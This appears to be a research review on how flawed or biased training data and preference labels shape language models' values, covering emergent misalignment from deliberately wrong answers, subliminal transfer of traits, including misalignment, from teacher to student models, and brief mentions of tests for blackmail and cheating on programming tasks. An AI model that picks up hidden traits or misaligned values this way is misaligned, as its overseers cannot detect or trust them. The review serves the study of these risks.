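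Even when all the training data is wrong, its effect can depend on how much there is. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Olmo 3 on bad career advice alone. A random 5% of the 5,900 examples, or about 295, caused as much misalignment as the whole set, but 1% did not. The examples also differed in influence. Removing the most influential fifth reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 40%, while removing the least influential fifth increased them to almost 55%. The most influential examples differed between models, so a developer can't rely on one list of dangerous examples for every model.

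The error rates in real datasets are mostly below the shares that caused broad effects. They were about 6% for ImageNet's validation labels in the 2021 audit, about 12% in the 2026 reannotation, and 6–21% in Nahum and colleagues' samples from four text datasets. The margin may be small, though, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was wrong, before any misaligned answers appeared. The harmlessness data in HH-RLHF looks worse. Chehbouni and colleagues judged 43.7% of its preferred answers harmful, and developers sometimes train models to imitate those preferred answers. But the small models in that study mainly learned to refuse, and the researchers did not test them for emergent misalignment.

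### Honest mistakes

Comparing percentages assumes that a mistake in a real dataset has the same effect as a deliberately wrong answer. There is good reason to doubt this, because in nearly all of these experiments a language model was told to write the wrong answers, so they share a consistent intention that honest mistakes lack. If a tired annotator occasionally approves bad medical advice, the dataset still looks like what a fallible but well-meaning adviser would produce. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Its instructions to a model that predicts emergent misalignment from training data contrast competent, intentional bad behaviour with random noise, and persistent bad behaviour with isolated errors.

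In an appendix, Wang and colleagues directly tested the effect of training on human mistakes. They trained GPT-4o on 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and, separately, on 6,000 vulnerable functions from public software. For comparison, they trained other models on good human answers and secure functions. Some models gave misaligned answers, but those models were also incoherent, and good data had nearly the same effect as bad. For example, one model trained on harmless Python functions advised a user to keep a neighbour off the lawn by urinating on it every morning. Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, whatever the dataset. The toxic persona feature was not very active either.

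This suggests that honest mistakes are much less dangerous than deliberate ones, even when they make up the whole dataset. The evidence is not conclusive, because incoherence appeared after only five to ten training steps, so the models that were still coherent may have learned very little from the mistakes. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote some of the human answers, training on them caused less incoherence and less misalignment, which supports the view that the unfamiliar style was responsible.

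Vetter and colleagues also had trouble producing the effect with human writing. They collected web documents that strongly activated the harmful persona features, many of them about villains and domination, and turned them into answers with minimal changes. Training on these answers made the models incoherent but rarely misaligned. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on those produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers with little incoherence. The difference could come from the question-and-answer format or from something about text written by models. Vetter and colleagues note that every fine-tuning dataset known to cause emergent misalignment was written by a language model.

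Neither study tests the ordinary case, a large and mostly sound set of example answers with honest mistakes scattered through it. A fair test would compare three models, one trained on data with honest human errors at rates of perhaps 5–20%, one on the same data with an equal number of deliberate errors instead, and one on corrected answers. Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that narrow faults can change a model's values, but until someone runs such a test, it remains weak evidence that ordinary label errors do.

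### Subliminal learning

Training data can also change a model when nothing in it is wrong. In 2025 Cloud and others told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than before, an effect they called subliminal learning. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, misalignment can also spread from teacher to student.

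A teacher's preference, such as a liking for cats, slightly alters which numbers it produces. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the preference's transfer to a student depends on a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Ignoring those places in training mostly prevents the transfer, and so does shuffling the numbers. The theory in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the shuffling result by saying that the signal has no meaning that would survive a change of form. A student that starts with the same weights as the teacher can best match the altered numbers by becoming more like the teacher, so it also picks up the preference. There is no reason for those numbers to be connected with cats in a different model.

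Most of the evidence supports this dependence on a shared base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated requests. Training on these answers improved letter counting by 16.8 percentage points in a student built on the same base model. A student built on a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Two newer studies differ on how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they trained a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when those instructions were the same in training and testing, and 19.9% when they differed. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning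 Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without the added weights, and even between models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes and architectures. Those experiments used models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, which may explain some of the difference.

It is also unclear whether students acquire a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the teacher usually loves the animal in question, so the student may only have learned to mention it more. If real preferences pass this way, checking each answer for mistakes would not catch them. The risk would be greatest when developers train a model on text from a closely related model, and less clear for data such as the Olmo 3 preference pairs, where many of the chosen answers came from a different family of models.

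## How much pretraining and example answers set a model's values

If earlier training has largely settled a model's values, even badly flawed preference labels could have little effect on those values. A model learns from far more text in pretraining than any preference dataset contains. Several recent studies suggest that pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or both shape a model's values more than later preference labels do.

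### Freedom or love

A reward model is supposed to represent annotators' preferences, but engineers build it by adapting an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for values that come from this base model. They examined ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma.

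The researchers ask a reward model "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", have it score each token in its vocabulary as the reply, and rank the results. In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model ranked versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, ranked "Freedom" first.

To test whether this pattern was general, the team used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest. They took words from a psychological dictionary for agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which would not happen if a model scored certain words highly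 whatever the question.

However, both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Christian and colleagues then looked at the language models that the reward models were built on. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words as answers. The split appeared in both the pretrained versions and the versions trained to follow instructions, so it cannot have originated in the reward models' preference labels.

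A second method treats the difference between two language models as a reward model. Working backwards from the ideal solution for preference training, the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. This ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the team multiplied its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. Suppose Llama answers "Freedom" 50% of the time and Gemma 10%. The weighted score is 0.3 × ln 5, or about 0.48. A nonsense token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion has a larger ratio, but its weighted score is practically zero.

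In the comparison between the two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from the two small models, using identical settings and preference data. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the reward models narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data made the final gap smaller, and roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to remove most of it.

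Two results suggest that 100,000 pairs are not always enough to close the gap between reward models built on different base models. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and about 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with the others. Two published reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

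This is strong evidence that a reward model's values come partly from its base model, not only from preference labels. It is weaker evidence about finished chatbots, because the team did not train a policy with these reward models, and naming the greatest thing in the world in one word is very different from giving advice about a job or a divorce. In the earlier token rankings, the choice of base model explained about 27% of the variation among reward models, so other influences may also be large.

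In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about politeness. They had models choose what someone would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake, and used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained two base models on two feedback datasets with two methods, in all eight combinations. The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training, but the base model appeared to affect the result more than the dataset or method did.

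The comparison probably understates the influence of labels. In the four combinations that used reinforcement learning, the same ready-made reward model scored the answers for every dataset, so the datasets' own labels mattered mainly in an earlier step, when the models imitated the chosen answers.

### Political text and fictional machines

Evidence about political views supports the same conclusion but cannot separate the effects of the different training stages. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify documents from the training data of three open model families. For Olmo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the main pretraining data, 6.28 to 1 in the example answers and 4.46 to 1 in the preference data.

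Across eight policy issues, the stances in the pretraining data correlated strongly with the models' stances, at 0.88 on average, and most models already showed this correlation before post-training. But the pretraining datasets contain very similar stances, and a correlation across eight issues may partly reflect that some policies are popular nearly everywhere. Showing that the text caused the models' views would require changing the text and training again.

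OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a different kind of value. Researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. Both copies then went through training in reasoning, without any safety training.

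On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy chose the better action more often. The two copies were mostly similar in ordinary chats and did not differ significantly, on average, when carrying out tasks. So values from earlier text can also fade. But these documents were a small addition late in the process, and the result may not apply to opinions that recur throughout the pretraining text.

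### Stances learned from example answers

*Value Drifts* is the study that most directly compares example answers with preference labels. It classes answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on one of two sets of example answers, WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations, with answers from GPT-3.5 in the version they describe. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated.

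The two datasets produced different stances on immigration, though neither was built to teach one. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised its average probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts matched the data, as about 72% of the relevant conversations in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

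Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on standard preference data, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They conclude that this caused little or no change, but their figures vary by training method. With UltraFeedback, direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised support for climate action by 0.01, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic method with a separate reward model, raised it by 0.20, and a third method, SimPO, by 0.27. The PPO and SimPO shifts are moderate, though most of the published shifts were smaller.

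### When both answers take the same side

The researchers think this is because the two answers in a standard pair usually express similar values. They measured this "value gap" as the distance between the stance probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The distance is zero if the probabilities match, and about 1.41 if one answer clearly supports a policy and the other clearly opposes it. The gap was very small for most pairs, even though the team had selected pairs on relevant topics. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and other aspects of style.

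A simple reward model shows why this matters. Suppose it scores an answer by its style and its stance, with weights $a$ and $b$. Only the difference between the two scores matters:

$$r_A - r_B = a\,(\text{style}_A - \text{style}_B) + b\,(\text{stance}_A - \text{stance}_B)$$

If both answers take the same stance, the second term is zero for any $b$, so the label contains no information about $b$ and training on it leaves $b$ unchanged. This may help explain why reward models keep some of their base model's preference for freedom or love, since few pairs are likely to require annotators to choose between the two. In a real network, style and stance are not fully separate, so training on pairs that share a stance can still shift the model's stance.

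To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a preference dataset with a deliberate value gap. For each of 9,453 prompts, they had another model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset, the supporting answer was always preferred, and in the other, the opposing answer was. The table shows how much the average probability of the favoured stance changed in the small Llama model after training on WildChat.

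| Topic | Stance the labels favoured | Change with DPO | Change with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | +0.53 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.46 | +0.08 |
| Abortion | Support | +0.84 | −0.01 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.90 | +0.01 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.44 | +0.05 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.57 | +0.04 |

With DPO, fewer than 10,000 pairs changed the model's stances far more than about 61,000 standard pairs had. Reversing the labels moved the stances in the opposite direction. Preference labels can therefore set a model's values when the paired answers express different stances.

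The contrast between DPO and PPO is harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the penalty for departing from the starting model. However, they also used a learning rate 20 times higher for DPO, which could account for much of the difference. Nor does PPO always have a small effect. In the results for the Llama model that had first trained on Alpaca, labels favouring opposition raised it by 0.37 on immigration and 0.42 on climate action with PPO, compared with 0.26 and 0.11 with DPO. (The published shifts for the Alpaca-trained Qwen model are identical to Llama's in every cell, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

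In a more controlled comparison, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They varied each group's share of the training data from 0% to 100%. The models' answers moved towards those of the group with the larger share. On survey questions that the training had not covered, the answers moved in the same direction, but less.

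One experiment started with 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B whose political leanings ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture of Republican and Democratic answers brought every copy back to the middle. DPO on a balanced mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to move back.

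The mathematics of training predicts this difference. Training on example answers pulls a model towards expressing each view as often as the examples do, wherever it began. Preference training then adjusts the stance those examples set, but if the labels are evenly split, the model's odds of taking each side don't change.

### Gemini without reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments used small models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues, reports a test on commercial models. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's usual mixture of examples. They then compared these models with the released versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

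The two kinds of model behaved very similarly. The tests covered moral dilemmas for an AI system, unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests and cheating on programming tasks, and the team also examined responses to 50,000 real user prompts. They conclude that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety properties, but warn that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

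In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader suggested that Gemini's safety training by reinforcement learning might be weak. Another asked how much of the behaviour comes from pretraining alone, which the experiment does not separate from SFT. Perhaps the example answers already showed the behaviour that later training rewarded, leaving little to change. The similarity shows that later training changed Gemini's behaviour little, but a reward that conflicted with the examples might have a much larger effect.

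### Which dispositions the labels contrast

Preference training has visibly changed some dispositions, which seems to conflict with these results. The clearest example is the HH-RLHF dataset. Training on it hardly changed how Bhatia and colleagues' models responded on abortion, but training on its harmless part made Chehbouni and colleagues' small models refuse many safe prompts.

The conflict largely disappears when we look at how the two answers in a pair differ. Many pairs in the harmless part compare an answer that goes along with a provocation to one that does not, so their labels carry a lot of information about refusing. Few pairs compare support for abortion to opposition to it. The stance measure would also miss some relevant differences because it counts both refusals and balanced discussions as neutral. A pair with one of each would have almost no value gap, even though it could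 teach a model when to refuse.

(Those small models had also imitated the chosen answers before DPO, so the preference step may not deserve all the credit for the refusals.)

Similarly, a label can teach a model sycophancy if one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Movva and colleagues' experiment on LMArena's votes is consistent with this, since reversing labels on refusals changed how a reward model handled safety questions.

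Faults in preference labels should therefore matter most for dispositions on which the paired answers differ. In current standard datasets, the answers differ more in length, tone, agreement and refusal than in positions on immigration or abortion. That could change as developers collect answers with deliberately varied values, as in Community Alignment. Annotators could then express more of what they care about, but their mistakes and the majority's preferences would also have more influence on a model's stances.

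### Choices behind the example answers

If example answers shape a model's values more than preference labels do, the people who choose those answers have more influence than the annotators who compare pairs of answers. Their choices are also labels, and can be poor ones. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, Bhatia and colleagues found that 62% were refusals or similar evasions and 38% were balanced discussions, so a model that learns neutrality from this data learns largely to avoid the question.

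The evasions came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. Preference labels used to train one model can therefore affect a second model trained on example answers from the first. Comparing the second model before and after its own preference training would not measure this effect.

Removing the examples that show an unwanted trait may not stop a model from learning it. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), the Gemini team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts with answers from different models. Flash learned Gemini's tendency to doubt that the year is 2026 from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not from the answers in the Olmo 3 data. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the Olmo ones removed the trait, but deleting the prompts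 and their answers had almost no effect. The team found the same pattern when it replaced or deleted answers to role-playing prompts and measured a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. Choosing which model writes the answers can therefore matter more than inspecting individual answers.

Liu and colleagues found that political and religious leanings also pass from a teacher model to a student model through the teacher's answers to ordinary tasks, including school mathematics problems. This happened even when the two models came from different families, unlike in some of the experiments on subliminal learning.

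Labelling choices also affect pretraining, through the filters used to select which pages a model learns from. But most pretraining text is human writing that no annotator judged. Nobody has shown whether the filters contribute to Llama's preference for freedom or Gemma's for love. To find out, researchers would have to pretrain the same model on differently filtered text and repeat the token rankings.

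## Correcting, preserving and replacing human labels

If faulty labels shape a model's conduct, better labels should change it. Developers have tried correcting labels that look wrong, preserving annotators' disagreements instead of taking a majority vote, and having models write the labels instead of people. Trying these remedies also tests whether labels shape conduct, although most studies of them report benchmark scores, not the model's values.

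### Correcting labels at scale

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe one of the largest efforts to clean preference data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs, including every pair that people had originally labelled, so most of the labels they checked had come from models or automatic rules.

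1. A language model describes each pair in the first stage: the kind of task, whether one answer is objectively better, how controversial the choice is and what a good answer needs. It also writes a short guideline for judging the pair.
2. Trained annotators check some of the pairs against these descriptions. They may use search engines and language models, but must make the final judgement themselves.
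3. The team trains a reward model on labels from language models and tests it on the checked labels. It then looks for new pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes. For a pair the model got wrong, it retrieves up to eight similar ones. For a pair the model got right with probability $p$, it retrieves $8(1-p)$, rounded up.
4. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team repeats the process for eight rounds.
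5. For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the team trains a second reward model on the checked labels alone. A pair stays if its label agrees with this model and with either the first reward model or the language models.

After eight rounds on an early version of the data, reward models trained on the original pairs scored an average of 72.2 on benchmarks. Filtering raised this to 79.0, and adding the rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised it to 83.0. Many of the rejected labels were therefore probably the wrong way round. People who checked a sample of the pairs reversed in the last step agreed with 92% of the reversals. Yeh and Li had less success. Reversing disputed labels gave worse results than keeping the original labels on three of their four datasets.

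The human work mattered, since filtering by language models and a reward model without human guidance reached a score of only 74.2. In a smaller experiment, annotators who saw just the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had the descriptions and outside tools raised it by 3.2. Many of the errors evidently arose because annotators lacked information, as with the mislabelled viper in ImageNet.

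The correction also affected trained chatbots. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, once against an earlier Skywork reward model and once against a new one of the same size. The chatbot's average score on four tests of answer quality was 31.6 with the earlier reward model and 40.9 with the new one. These tests measure general quality, not whether the chatbot's values changed. The result closest to values is for the reward models themselves, whose score on a test of choosing the least harmful of several answers rose from 56.8 to 82.8.

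### What a filter removes along with mistakes

A filter that removes labels contradicting a reward model's predictions cannot distinguish a mistake from a minority view. Suppose 1,000 people each label one of 1,000 similar pairs of answers. 700 people prefer the first kind of answer and 300 the second, but 10% of each group click the wrong button. The second kind then gets 270 sincere labels and 70 mistaken ones. If the reward model has learned the majority's preference, the filter deletes all 340. The remaining 660 labels all favour the first kind, so the annotators appear to be unanimous.

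The Skywork procedure runs this risk. Its annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded a pair if they couldn't decide which answer was better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may not fully capture minority preferences. The overall loss may be modest, because language models classified about 75% of the first-stage pairs as objective and only 6% as highly controversial. But pairs that bear on values are probably concentrated in that small controversial group. The filter is most likely to delete sincere labels there, and benchmarks are least likely to detect the loss.

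Even sincere disagreement may be worth filtering. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn irrelevant features, such as text formatting, though they describe this finding as under-studied.

### One split vote under three methods

Three of the five annotators labelled the tweet about "a weirdo making memes online" toxic. Majority voting reduces their votes to the label "toxic", whereas a soft label keeps the share who chose it, 0.6. Training on this share is equivalent to training on all five votes separately, so the classifier isn't trained as if the annotators had been unanimous, as it would be with majority voting.

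In jury learning, which Gordon and others introduced in 2022, a model learns to predict each annotator's label, and the person using it chooses which kinds of annotator should decide. Suppose two thirds of the annotators belong to a group in which 70% call such tweets toxic, and the rest to a group in which 40% do. A jury in the same proportions, with eight members from the first group and four from the second, gives an expected vote of 60% for "toxic". A jury with three from the first and nine from the second lowers the expected vote to 47.5%, which changes the verdict.

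| Method | What it keeps from the tweet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Toxic" | Toxic |
| Soft label | 60% toxic | 60% toxic |
| Jury of eight and four | Each vote and who cast it | 60% toxic |
| Jury of three and nine | Each vote and who cast it | 47.5% toxic |

Someone still has to choose the jury, because no method can derive the right one from the votes. The jurors' answers are also predictions, which could stereotype the groups the jurors are supposed to represent.

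*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared majority votes, soft labels and a separate output for each of 106 annotators. It used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. The last column shows the classifiers' average confidence when they misclassified posts that had divided annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive".

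| Training labels | Accuracy when annotators agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training methods cannot solve the problem and that the annotation itself must change. But they count only one label per post as correct. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain kind of post hateful and the rest would call it offensive. Three annotators will split two to one for "hateful" with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and for "offensive" with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288. So 60% of the split votes favour "hateful", and even a classifier given the true proportions would be right only 60% of the time. An accuracy of 58% on such posts may be close to the best possible.

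Soft labels should lower a model's confidence on disputed posts. The third method, by contrast, averages the 106 predictions at the end, which merges the votes again. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they couldn't test jury learning because HateXplain does not record annotators' demographics.

### Rewards that allow for disagreement

Reward models can also preserve some of the disagreement between annotators. Suppose every annotator would give one answer 3 points out of 5, while half would give another answer 5 and half would give it 1. Both answers average 3, so a single score cannot distinguish them. A distributional reward model predicts the range of scores as well as the average, so a developer can avoid the divisive answer or treat the prompt differently. Zhang and colleagues built models of this kind that were moderately good at recognising pairs of answers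 on which annotators disagreed, but did not use them to train a chatbot.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, instead made the required gap between two scores depend on the vote. A unanimous vote adds 1 to the gap, a three-to-two vote adds 0.2, and an even split adds 0. Since most datasets have one label per pair, they had Llama 3 70B produce ten votes for each. On a small test of 106 pairs with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of the public's preference rose modestly, from 0.57 to 0.63. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that the artificial votes may misrepresent real people.

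The method that Huang and colleagues published in July 2026 weights votes by reliability. It first guesses the true preference for each pair, then estimates how often each annotator matches these guesses. It gives reliable annotators more influence, revises the guesses and repeats the process until they settle. Finally, it drops the pairs it considers ties and weights the others by how strongly the annotators agree:

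$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad w = \tfrac12\left(\tanh s + 1\right)$$

Here $P$ is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one answer. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, $P$ is 0.6 and the pair's weight $w$ is 0.51. A unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, so the split pair counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

When Huang and colleagues applied the method to direct preference optimisation with Llama 3 8B, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on MultiPref and from 28.8% to 31.8% on HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so they treated everyone who gave the first rating for a pair as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on.

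Most of the gain on MultiPref came from re-estimating the preferences, which alone raised the win rate to 37.5%, compared with 35.8% for the weights alone. Re-estimation also increased the share of pairs dropped as ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. The method is therefore closer to correction than to preservation. It assumes that each pair has one true preference, so someone who consistently holds a minority view will tend to look unreliable. Huang and colleagues used only helpfulness ratings and did not measure the models' values.

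### Conduct after training on every rating

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how annotator disagreement affects a model's behaviour. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender, with about three people rating each answer. The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using direct preference optimisation and five ways of handling disagreement. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity.

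| Labels used for training | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

The way researchers combine labels can therefore change how a model behaves. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though an average also hides who disagreed. The benefit may have come from preserving the strength of people's judgements, which both methods do, rather than from keeping minority ratings separate. Finer scales also helped, as the same ratings on a two-point scale reduced toxicity by only 0.198.

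The poor result for unanimous ratings is harder to interpret. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 answers, which would leave about 260 for training. Training on a random sample of 260 answers would have shown how much of the drop in performance came from the smaller dataset.

Changing whose ratings a model learned from had a smaller effect. Training on women's ratings led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on an equal number of men's, and training on liberals' ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.049 compared with conservatives'. Neither difference carried over to the other quality, which is some evidence against a broad change in values. However, training on emotional awareness ratings also reduced toxicity by about 0.146, so much of the general improvement apparently did not depend on which quality people had rated.

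### Diversity as an end in itself

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that sincere disagreement is worth preserving for its own sake, even if this doesn't improve a model's scores. They ask developers to recruit varied annotators and publish each person's labels.

They also cite Zhang and colleagues as showing that annotation errors cause fewer than 25% of disagreements in preference data, but this misreads the study. Its "errors" class covers mistakes in the chatbots' answers, and the share of disagreements caused by annotators' mistakes is unknown.

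A more basic objection is that a system must still act. A chatbot can't both comply with a request and refuse it. Xu and colleagues accept that a single decision is sometimes unavoidable and compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions. The comparison works well for datasets, where the votes can remain available after someone has chosen a label. But if a filter has deleted a person's harmless comment, a record of the dissent doesn't restore it.

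*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that even coherent and legitimate preferences can lead to social dysfunction. It supports the criticism of training towards a single target, but warns that a procedure may endorse values that violate a minimum standard if its participants hold them.

Preserving votes also cannot recover a view that no answer expressed. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes the Community Alignment dataset, English answers from 21 models almost all fell in the part of a values survey that favours secular views and self-expression. That part matched only 41% of people's preference scores. In 60–80% of cases, none of the four answers in a set expressed traditional values or priorities such as security.

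### Labels written by models

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, replaces some human labels with a model's judgements. Developers write principles, such as that an answer should not help someone commit a crime. A model then reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, and its choice between the answers becomes the preference label. Auditors can check that label against the written principle. The annotators who labelled the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF had no such written standard. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass human disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. Disagreement about values then shifts from the labels to the principles, where it is easier to see.

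A judge following a written principle can still be biased. Earlier evidence showed that language models acting as judges often preferred flattery, and that one tended to prefer compliance on requests where people disagreed about whether to refuse. In the Skywork project, language models alone matched the human-checked labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, while people working without language models matched 81% and 76%. The difference is larger on subjective pairs, but the comparison favours people because the checked labels were also human judgements. Liu and colleagues also noticed that different language models had their own strong biases.

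Replacing human labels with a model's may still have little effect on how the trained model behaves. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on 14 preference datasets. Before this training, the model had a safety score of 91.8, based on avoiding toxic text and refusing the right requests.

| Preference data | Source of the labels | Safety score |
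|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | People | 90.7 |
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 89.5 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | GPT-4 | 92.1 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 93.1 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | People | 58.1 |

The two AlpacaFarm results are close, although there were about twice as many GPT-4 labels. The largest difference is between two sets of human labels, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), which conflict about when to refuse. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But Movva and colleagues reversed LMArena labels in a reward model, and their results suggest that the labels explain part of the gap.

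*Helpful or Safe?* argues that UltraFeedback's labels favour helpfulness over safety. Two general reward models agreed with 73.0% and 74.6% of the labels in a sample of 500 pairs, but a scorer trained on safety data agreed with only 45.2%. UltraFeedback scores helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, so its labels are, unsurprisingly, a poor measure of safety. But 45.2% is only slightly below chance, which doesn't show that the labels consistently favour unsafe answers, and many of the pairs may not involve safety at all. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, training on UltraFeedback left the model's safety score almost unchanged.

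### The scoring fault in UltraFeedback

GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's answers on separate aspects, such as honesty and helpfulness, and also wrote a critique of each with an overall score. Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted the answers by overall score and found that some with the highest score, 10, had highly negative critiques. It narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. These are clear label errors because the scores contradict GPT-4's own critiques, and they make some very bad answers look like the best ones.

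Developers had used the original overall scores to train a chatbot called Zephyr. Argilla trained another, Notus, in the same way, but chose the preferred answers by their average aspect ratings. This changed the preferred answer for about half of the prompts.

| | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| Average of academic tests | 52.2 | 52.9 |

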